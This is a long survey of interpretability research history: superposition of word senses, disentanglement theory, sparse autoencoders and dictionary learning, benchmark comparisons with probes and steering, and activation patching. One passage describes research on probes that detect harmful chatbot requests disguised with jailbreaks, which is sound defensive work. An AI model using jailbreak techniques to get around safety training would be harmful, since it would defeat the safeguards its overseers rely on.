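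To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word, and trained a vector for it. With ten such pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9. The similarity stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

Recovering the senses is harder, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum. Arora and colleagues therefore assumed that each word combines at most five vectors from a common stock, and that this stock is much smaller than the vocabulary, so different words must share vectors. For example, "tie", "trousers" and "blouse" must share a clothing vector. Using a form of dictionary learning, they found a stock of about 2,000 vectors. The five for "tie" included vectors near "trousers", "goalless" and "cables", but also a mistaken one near "soprano".

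They then gave the program 200 ambiguous words, each with 20 possible senses, some of which belonged to other words. When it picked four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well.

These word vectors had 300 dimensions, so the 2,000 directions also outnumber the dimensions. But the senses of a word mix for a different reason than the features in the toy models. Training gives each word one vector for all its contexts, so the vector always contains every sense. In the toy models, features share neurons because there are too few neurons, and sharing works best when the features are rarely active together.

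### The dispute over new names

The critic who objected to the name "contrast-consistent search" in 2023 had a similar complaint about "polysemanticity" and "superposition". When Olah and colleagues wrote their 2017 and 2020 articles, "entanglement" was the more common term and already had a large literature. In the 2020 article, they briefly acknowledged that this literature dealt with essentially the same problem, but cited none of it. The critic thought the new terms had cut a generation of safety researchers off from earlier work, particularly on training networks to be easier to interpret. In 2022, for example, Anthropic introduced an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, and the critic pointed out that AlexNet had used a form of such competition ten years earlier.

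Whether the two groups were studying the same thing depends on which of the terms one compares:

| Term | What it describes | Does it require more features than neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed representation (1986) | A concept is a pattern over many units | No |
| Distributed coding (1989) | Units identify an item jointly | Only in the second of the two meanings above |
| Entanglement (2012) | Each coordinate mixes several factors | No |
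| Superposition of word senses (2016) | A word's vector is a sum of vectors for its senses | No, though the recovered stock was larger than the number of dimensions |
| Polysemantic neuron (2020) | A neuron responds to unrelated things | No |
| Superposition (2022) | A layer stores more features than it has neurons | Yes |

The critic is largely right about polysemantic neurons, since a layer full of them is more or less an entangled representation, but superposition is different. Disentanglement researchers mostly studied generative models, which produce new data such as pictures, and assumed that a few independent factors explain the data. They tried to give each factor its own coordinate, which is impossible if there are more features than coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why disentanglement is so difficult, since many rare features may together matter a lot.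 Thorpe's work and the study of word senses are closer precedents for superposition.

Later papers also gave more credit. Elhage and colleagues discuss disentanglement, compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a shorter one) and theories of coding in the brain. But they trace the idea of superposition in neural networks to two origins, neither of which is the work on word senses. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) cite three works for the superposition hypothesis and call dictionary learning a "standard method".

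Some readers of the critic's post defended the new terms. One argued that different names for the same idea can preserve useful differences in how people think about it, and doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points with similar experiments. The critic replied that isolation had led to confusion and redundant work, and that missing citations were not the main problem.

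The toy models support the reader's view because they showed when a network will store extra features and why it needs a ReLU to do so. The work on entanglement had not shown this. But the critic's worry about isolation was reasonable, since disentanglement researchers had already learned an important lesson about recovering features from data alone.

### Why data alone cannot identify the features

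Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions. Suppose that two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow the same bell curve centred on 0, and that together they determine a picture. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

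These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so we can equally well describe the same pictures as generated from u₁ and u₂. But the two descriptions are entangled, since changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂. A method given only the pictures can't determine which pair is the real one, and if it recovers one pair, it has failed to recover the other.

The theorem also covers other distributions. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, one can convert them to bell curves, rotate them as above and convert them back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even unlimited data would not help. Locatello and colleagues credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with a similar result from 1999, in research on separating mixed signals, and add an explicit way to construct a second set of factors that is completely entangled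 with the first.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting (a seed determines the random numbers that training starts from). The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. They found no reliable way to pick out good runs without labels. When they chose settings that had scored well on a different data set and a different measure, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 54.9% of trials.

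This does not rule out finding features in superposition, because the theorem assumes that a factor varies continuously, whereas a sparse feature is exactly 0 most of the time. Sparsity is the kind of extra assumption that Locatello and colleagues say is necessary. If two features are rarely active together, describing an input usually takes one number with the original features but two with the rotated ones, so a search for the sparsest description will favour the original features.

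But the assumption can fail. If nearly all the red things in a data set are triangles, a single "red triangle" feature gives a sparser description than separate features for "red" and "triangle", even if the network represents colour and shape separately. A method can then rebuild the activations almost perfectly and still find the wrong features. Researchers who later searched language models for features therefore had good reason to state their assumptions, compare several random seeds and test their methods on networks whose features they already knew.

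Elhage and colleagues used toy models partly because the features in them are known, but their main text discusses disentanglement without mentioning the impossibility result. Sparse autoencoders have since shown the same dependence on random seeds. Barez and colleagues report that retraining one with a different seed often preserves fewer than half of its features.

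## Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

A layer with more features than neurons can't represent each feature with its own neuron. But if only a few features are active at a time, dictionary learning may be able to recover each feature's direction from a large collection of activation vectors. Neuroscientists, statisticians and language researchers had used dictionary learning for years before AI safety researchers adopted one form of it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in 2023.

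### The problem and a shortcut

A dictionary is a matrix D whose columns are directions. Given many activation vectors, dictionary learning looks for a dictionary and, for each vector x, a list of numbers z, called its code, such that

x ≈ Dz

and most entries of z are 0. The dictionary usually has more columns than x has numbers, so a vector can have many exact codes. Take the three directions that shared two neurons in the previous section: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The vector (1, 0) equals A, but it also equals −B − C, so (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) are both exact codes for it. Dictionary learning prefers the first because it has fewer non-zero entries.

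Older methods search for the codes. They hold the dictionary fixed and look for a good sparse code for each vector, then use the codes to improve the dictionary, and repeat. An SAE replaces the search with a single calculation:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

The first formula is the encoder, which computes the code. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize the average of

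‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where λ sets how strongly the penalty pushes the entries of z towards 0. Researchers also have to control the length of D's columns. Otherwise the SAE could halve every entry of z and double every column, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The shortcut makes it practical to train on billions of vectors, but it causes errors that a search would avoid. Suppose A and B are both active with strength 1, so that x = (0.5, 0.87) and the right code is (1, 1, 0). An encoder that reads x along the three directions gets (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds only half of the vector. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code, but the encoder would then give A a strength of 2 instead of 1 whenever A is active alone. A search can repeatedly subtract the part of x that the code already rebuilds, read the remainder along the same directions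 and add the result to the code, so that the first two entries rise from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and approach 1.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out that Gregor and LeCun found single-step encoders too weak in 2010. Bricken and colleagues used one in 2023 and saw its weakness as a possible advantage, because a language model's own layers also compute in single steps. A more powerful search might find features in the activations that the model can't extract. Which encoder is better therefore depends on whether the aim is to describe the activations or to find out what the model does with them.

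### Shrinkage

The penalty that makes codes sparse also distorts them. Suppose that the correct value of an entry is 1 and that λ is 0.2. If the direction has length 1 and no other feature is active, the SAE does best by minimizing

(1 − z)² + 0.2z.

The derivative, −2(1 − z) + 0.2, is 0 at z = 0.9. At that point the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.2 at the correct value. The penalty takes the same 0.1 from every active entry, so weak features suffer most:

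| Correct value | Value that minimizes the loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 100% |

Statisticians call this shrinkage and knew it well from the lasso, a regression method that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996 and that uses the same penalty. One of their remedies is to use the penalty only to choose which entries are non-zero, and then estimate their sizes without it.

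In early 2024, a forum post by Wright and Sharkey described the same problem in SAEs, calling it "feature suppression". Later that year, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues fixed it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by splitting the encoder in two. One part decides which features are active, the other computes how active they are, and the penalty applies only to the first. This builds the statisticians' remedy into a neural network. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction error.

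Another fix for shrinkage already existed when the problem was found in SAEs. In 2013 Makhzani and Frey had trained autoencoders that keep the k largest entries of the code and set the rest to 0. This rule needs no sparsity penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it in 2024 for SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations, crediting Makhzani and Frey, and it is now the most common choice.

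### From the visual cortex to word vectors

The method's best-known ancestor is a 1996 study of vision, in which Olshausen and Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs from sparse codes. Most of the patterns in the resulting dictionary were short edges or bars, each at a particular place and angle. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to similar patterns, which suggested that the brain might use a sparse code too.

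Engineers then developed faster algorithms. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary one column at a time. In his 2011 course notes, Andrew Ng described a sparse autoencoder trained by gradient descent. He set a target for each hidden unit's average activation over the whole data set and penalized departures from it, rather than penalizing the total activity in each code.

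Language researchers used sparse codes to make word vectors readable. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues computed sparse, non-negative vectors from word counts. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied dictionary learning to finished word vectors, using a sparsity penalty that also shrinks the codes. When Subramanian and colleagues introduced SPINE in 2017, they called the 2015 work the closest match to their own goal and used it as their main comparison.

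SPINE seems to have been the first use of an SAE to interpret learned representations of language. Its loss has three terms:

- the reconstruction error;
- a version of Ng's penalty, which applies only when a unit's average activation exceeds the target of 0.15;
- a penalty z(1 − z) on each entry, which is largest at 0.5 and so pushes entries towards 0 or 1.

To test the result, Subramanian and colleagues took the four words with the highest values on one dimension, mixed in a word that scored low on it, and asked people to find the intruder. This is easy only if the four words have something in common. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

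| Starting vectors | Original vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Guessing among five words would be right 20% of the time, so the original dimensions meant almost nothing to people. SPINE's vectors also worked about as well as the originals in tasks such as classifying news. Increasing the number of dimensions from 1,000 to 2,000 or more made the vectors easier to interpret but much worse at these tasks.

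Subramanian and colleagues also tried the plain penalty on total activity that later SAEs used. It gave equally coherent dimensions only when it was very strong, which raised the reconstruction error. They noticed that this penalty is the same whether two units split the activity equally or one of them is inactive for every word. Both observations would have been useful to the researchers who trained SAEs on language models six years later.

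SPINE remained known in NLP, but its origins became confused. Subramanian and colleagues used the term "k-sparse" for Ng's kind of autoencoder. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* instead traces SPINE's autoencoder to Makhzani and Frey, although SPINE does not use their rule of keeping the k largest entries.

### From word vectors to transformers

Bruno Olshausen helped bring dictionary learning from vision to language. In 2019, he and Juexiao Zhang, with other colleagues, split word vectors into "word factors". *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), which he wrote with Yun, Chen and LeCun, extended the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer computes a new vector for a word each time the word occurs, so the vector can reflect the context.

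Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for the vectors from all layers of BERT, using an older search method instead of an autoencoder. They interpreted each direction in the dictionary from the texts that activated it most. Some directions separated the senses of an ambiguous word, and others responded to patterns across a sentence or a longer passage. They credited Zhang and colleagues and the study of word senses by Arora, Li and colleagues. By 2021, NLP researchers had used SAEs on word vectors and dictionary learning on a transformer, but had not trained an SAE on a transformer's vectors.

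### Concept extraction in computer vision

Computer-vision researchers came to dictionary learning by a different route. TCAV, which measures how much a classifier relies on a concept, requires someone to choose the concept and collect examples of it. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues, including Been Kim of the TCAV team, automated this step with ACE. ACE cuts photographs of one class into segments, runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. TCAV then scores each group, such as wheels in photographs of police vans, as a candidate concept.

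Grouping assigns each segment to a single concept. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, instead uses non-negative matrix factorization. This approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One table contains the concepts' directions, and the other gives the amount of each concept in each piece of a photograph, so a piece can be partly wheel and partly road.

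In June 2023 Fel and colleagues showed that these methods are forms of dictionary learning that differ only in their constraints. The SAE, in the last row here, fits the same scheme:

| Method | What it requires of x ≈ Dz |
|---|---|
| Grouping by similarity, or k-means (ACE) | One entry of z is 1 and the others are 0 |
| Principal component analysis | The columns of D are at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (CRAFT) | Neither D nor z contains negative numbers |
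| Sparse autoencoder | A simple encoder computes z, and few entries are non-zero |

The table also shows a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Principal component analysis gives the smallest squared error of any dictionary of the same size, but nearly all the entries in its codes are non-zero. k-means gives the sparsest possible codes but reconstructs the activations poorly. Fel and colleagues compared methods on these and other properties, including whether a method finds the same concepts again on other data.

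The best-known SAE papers on language models appeared three and four months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite neither ACE nor CRAFT. The vision work mostly used dictionaries much smaller than the activation vectors, fitted to one class at a time, so it offered no ready-made way to find thousands of overlapping features. But it included tests of concept quality and stability similar to those SAE researchers later had to develop.

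### The SAE papers of 2023 and 2024

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many directions as the activation vector had dimensions. Training took less than an hour on one GPU. They had GPT-4 describe each direction and tested the descriptions with the simulation method that Bills and colleagues had introduced for neurons.

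On average, the SAE's directions scored higher than individual coordinates, random directions and the output of two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Individual scores could also be low, and the first five directions in one dictionary, shown without selection, scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The researchers also report clearer cases, such as a direction that responds to certain apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to "s" as the next token.

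Their dictionaries missed a lot of information. When they replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. As they varied λ, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly and no setting stood out, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

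Cunningham and colleagues also used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with W equal to the transpose of D. They expected the direction used to detect a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it. Haufe and colleagues had shown ten years earlier that the two can differ considerably when other signals overlap with the one of interest, and features in superposition always overlap. In the layers where Cunningham and colleagues had the most trouble, separate matrices kept more features active. Later SAEs have mostly used separate matrices.

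Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and based their main analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Some features, such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences, were specific enough to check against a rule. These results were strong evidence that an SAE could find clear features where neurons were polysemantic, but only for a tiny model.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the Pythia study, was a co-author. The team trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

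One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery or security holes in code, and changing them changed the model's answers. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since a model needs to represent lying to understand a story about a liar.

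| Work | What the researchers decomposed | Forerunners they credit |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | All layers of BERT | Studies of word vectors from 2018 and 2019 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Olshausen and Field, Yun and colleagues, Conjecture's forum post |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | A one-layer model | Studies of word vectors, including SPINE |
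| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Dictionary learning as a standard method, the 2023 SAE papers |

These groups worked at a larger scale, extracted features from inside a working language model, and tested how changing those features affected the output. SPINE had applied an SAE to language representations before them, but it used fixed word vectors, which left no further computation to intervene on.

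Later researchers took up the method more readily than the warnings about it. About 65% of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live features. Subramanian and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that a penalty on total activity does nothing to discourage dead features.

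The reverse problem also occurred. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that some features in their SAEs were active on a large share of tokens and hard to interpret. Their penalty counted active features, so it depended only on how often features were active on average. It was the same whether one feature was active on 50% of tokens and another never, or both were active on 25%. The researchers added a term that sums the squares of these frequencies, which gives 0.25 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. This removed most of the overactive features and reduced accuracy slightly. The new term resembles SPINE's version of Ng's penalty, which squares the amount by which a unit's average activation exceeds its target.

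### Different runs, different dictionaries

Liv Gorton brought SAEs back to vision in 2024 by training them on GoogLeNet, the classifier that the Circuits researchers had studied by hand. Those researchers had found a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles, with some angles missing. Gorton found SAE features that detect curves at some of the missing angles. This is good evidence for the method, because the earlier work had suggested which detectors were missing.

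Fel and colleagues found a more serious problem in larger vision models. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), they reported that SAEs trained in the same way on similar data could produce very different dictionaries. They made the dictionaries more stable by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or close to one, an idea from a 1994 statistical method called archetypal analysis. SAEs trained on language models are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, and the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

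Locatello, whose 2018 theorem showed that data alone can't identify its underlying factors, also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Nelson and Karaletsos. Nelson and colleagues relate their work to that theorem and to compressed sensing, where mathematicians had worked out when a sparse code is unique. Roughly, directions that are active together must be nearly at right angles to each other, so that no other small set of directions can produce the same sum. They prove that without such a condition, two SAEs with identical dictionaries can give different codes for the same input.

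They therefore measured codes as well as dictionaries. They trained SAEs from different seeds, with 40 active features per input, then matched features between SAEs and compared which were active on the same inputs. They defined overlap as the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
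| Standard (k largest entries) | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Negative entries, a penalty on similar directions, and a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 active features match. Allowing negative entries raises this to about 31, perhaps because one direction can then represent both a concept and its opposite. The five-step encoder corrects the kind of mistake in the example with A and B, and it gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data. On the real model, it had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement. More stable SAEs were no better at finding concepts that people had specified beforehand.

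Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a low reconstruction error can mislead in another way. They built artificial data with four known features, and an SAE reconstructed it almost perfectly even though none of its directions matched any of them. They address this by tying some of the directions to known concepts during training. This works well but gives up part of the method's main attraction, that nobody has to say in advance what to look for. Their analysis also covers transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which share a dictionary among several layers.

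Stability matters a great deal if researchers want an SAE to give a complete list of a model's features, because two runs that give different lists can't both be complete. It matters less if they use the SAE only to generate hypotheses that they then test.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. Over the following year, several groups tested whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods could not.

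Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. In the first, a method had to detect whether a text contained a concept. In the second, it had to steer the model into working the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean,

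3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, so a method can't make up for ignoring the question by mentioning the concept constantly. For detection, the score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
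| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection. A difference of means, which takes a moment to compute from 144 examples, beat them on both tasks. The table also supports the lesson from neuroimaging, because probes and differences of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering.

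The comparison is not entirely fair to SAEs. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic labels of SAE features, and many of these labels describe single words and miss broader ideas. They acknowledge that bad labels explain part of the result. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Counting words did nearly as well, so the detection task may measure vocabulary spotting more than understanding of a concept.

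Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot because they expected SAEs to outperform ordinary probes on it. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They reasoned that an ordinary probe might learn accidental features of the training examples, while a detector built from a few clear concepts should carry over to new examples.

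The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples, while detectors with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests but did worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost accuracy, mostly on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

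An SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the two kinds of request, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the probes' high scores. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could uncover such flaws too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about the same study, they describe a pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the team found a strong enough method to compare them with.

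Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. They considered their own result too weak to justify changing their research priorities, but several groups had looked for clear successes with SAEs and found few. The team therefore made SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as a tool for exploring unexpected behaviour.

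### The reply of 2026

Other groups continued to work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* covers work on search engines, on removing knowledge from models and on making them refuse harmful requests. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* responded directly to Wu and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the SAEs were better than the labels given to their features.

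They replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. Then they ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B. With tags from several of the sites, the average score was close to Wu and colleagues' result for LoRA and far above earlier SAE scores.

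In one example, they amplified a feature labelled "alcohol" and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. In another, they amplified the feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. The model gave a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the question.

The improvement is compatible with the earlier result because the two studies selected concepts differently. Wu and colleagues started with 500 concepts and needed a feature for each. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept the best-matching pairs, so their average excluded concepts without a good feature. They also used other layers and simpler concepts, which raised the scores for prompting as well. Prompting still outperformed the SAEs, and the method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

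They steer with the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's, citing Haufe and colleagues for the reason, which shows that they had learned one lesson from earlier work.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAEs for controlling models, and describe steering as "controlled damage", but they value it as a way to test feature labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown with BERT that a label can reflect the researcher's choice of texts, and labels based on Stack Exchange posts could mislead in the same way. But if turning up the "dinosaur" feature makes a model suggest dinosaur names for a YouTube channel about graduate school, the label describes the feature's effect on the model as well as the posts in which it was active.

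## Swapping and removing activations to test causes

A successful probe or a good neuron label shows that an activation correlates with a concept, but not that the network uses that activation. A neuron could be active on every French text in a collection and on no other text, yet not affect the output because all its outgoing weights are zero. To learn whether a network uses an activation, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

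### Two basic tests

Ablation removes an activation by replacing it with a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many inputs. Swapping replaces the activation with its value on another input.

Suppose that a language model can do arithmetic, and we suspect that one of its activation vectors, h, holds the total of the numbers in brackets. We run the model on two problems:

(2 + 6) × 3 = 24

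(1 + 4) × 7 = 35

Then we run it on the first problem again, but with h taken from the second. Each hypothesis about h predicts a different answer:

| What h holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The total in brackets | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| The first number | (1 + 6) × 3 = 21 |
| The number after the brackets | (2 + 6) × 7 = 56 |
| Nothing the model uses | 24 |

An answer of 15 is good evidence for our hypothesis, especially if the same swap works for many other pairs of problems.

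Removal is less informative. If we set h to zero and the model gets the answer wrong, we learn that it needs something from h but not what. The model may also fail because the zero itself is abnormal. If a number in h normally lies between 10 and 12, the later layers have never received a zero there. Replacing the number with its average, 11, is less abnormal, but a vector of averages can still be a combination that no real input produces.

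### Removal in image networks

Neuroscientists have long studied brain regions by looking at what goes wrong when one is damaged. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this idea to test whether neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture are important. Many researchers had already singled out selective neurons like these as interesting, including object detectors in image networks and the sentiment neuron in a language network.

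They measured a neuron's selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network for classifying small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others. Batch normalisation, which Bau and colleagues had found to reduce the number of concept detectors, also reduced selectivity,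 even though it made networks more robust to the removal of neurons.

These results count against the assumption that an easily labelled neuron must matter. But they don't show that selective neurons are useless, because removing one neuron at a time misses redundancy. If two neurons carry the same information, the network can still work after losing either one, but not after losing both. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single neurons in 2018, but when they removed neurons cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be beneficial. Averaging over all classes can also hide a neuron's importance. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes and needs a neuron for only one of them, removing that neuron can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

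*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains that removing a neuron from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place, because the network learned to work with that neuron present. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that raised or lowered selectivity. Networks could do well with much less selectivity than they normally develop. The role of selectivity also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning in the early stages.

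Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, combined removal with labelling. They studied image generators and began with network dissection. In a generator of church photographs, for example, they found neurons whose active regions matched the trees. They warned that such a neuron "might not actually cause that output", so they also switched neurons off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a high value. They defined the average causal effect of a set of neurons on trees as

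(average tree area with the neurons on) − (average tree area with them off),

divided by the usual tree area. If trees normally cover 20% of a picture, and cover 30% with the neurons on and 10% with them off, the effect is (30 − 10)/20 = 1.

Objects usually depended on several neurons, and there were too many possible sets to test them all. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each neuron a setting between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, and used gradient descent to find a small set with a large effect. As they removed more of the tree neurons, the trees disappeared while the buildings stayed. They could also add trees elsewhere in a picture and remove neurons that caused visible flaws. They credited Morcos and colleagues with earlier experiments that removed neurons to see whether the network got worse, and went further by testing what a set of neurons did.

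### One technique with several names

Swapping became common in research on language models. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used it to look for the parts of a model responsible for gender stereotypes, calling it causal mediation analysis, a term from statistics. Suppose that changing "nurse" to "man" in a prompt lowers a model's score for "she" by 8, which is the total effect. If the prompt still says "nurse" but one neuron is given its activation from the "man" prompt, and the score falls by 2, that drop is the neuron's indirect effect, the part of the effect that passes through it. If the prompt says "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" activation, the remaining change is the direct effect.

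Later that year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published the same kind of swap under the name "interchange intervention". They built on work by Beckers and Halpern on when a simple causal model is a valid summary of a more detailed one. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they used an early version of their method to study how language models handle negation and relations between word meanings.

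One of Geiger's co-authors wrote in 2026 that Geiger had found the technique independently, but that the team knew of Vig and colleagues' work by the time they published, and cited it extensively. The co-author isn't a neutral witness, but the account is more believable because it credits the other team with finding the technique first. Readers could not have learned about the independent discovery from the reference list alone, since the citation came after Geiger had the idea.

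Two more names followed in 2022:

| Name | Work | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Swap in an activation from a changed prompt and measure the indirect effect |
| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Swap in an activation from another input and compare the answer with an algorithm's prediction |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Add noise to part of the input, then restore the original activations in one place at a time |
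| Activation patching | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Swap in an activation from another input |

Causal tracing differs a little from the other methods because the noise does not come from a real input. Meng and colleagues used it to look for where a model stores facts. Their team was well connected across fields through David Bau, who had led both dissection projects in computer vision, and Yonatan Belinkov, a language researcher who had also worked on Vig and colleagues' study. The history became unclear mainly in guides for newcomers, such as the 2022 guide that Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss.

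The new names also caused technical confusion. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use "activation patching" only for swaps, some include removal, and others include almost any change to an activation. It proposes keeping "activation patching" as the broad term and using "interchange intervention" for swaps. "Path patching" is another variant, in which the swapped activation affects only chosen later parts of the network, so it tests a connection and not just a component.

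### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

A single swap tests one claim about one place in a network, but researchers often want to test a whole explanation, such as "the model adds the numbers in brackets and then multiplies". Two groups developed methods for this. In both, researchers first write the explanation as a small algorithm and state which part of the network corresponds to each step.

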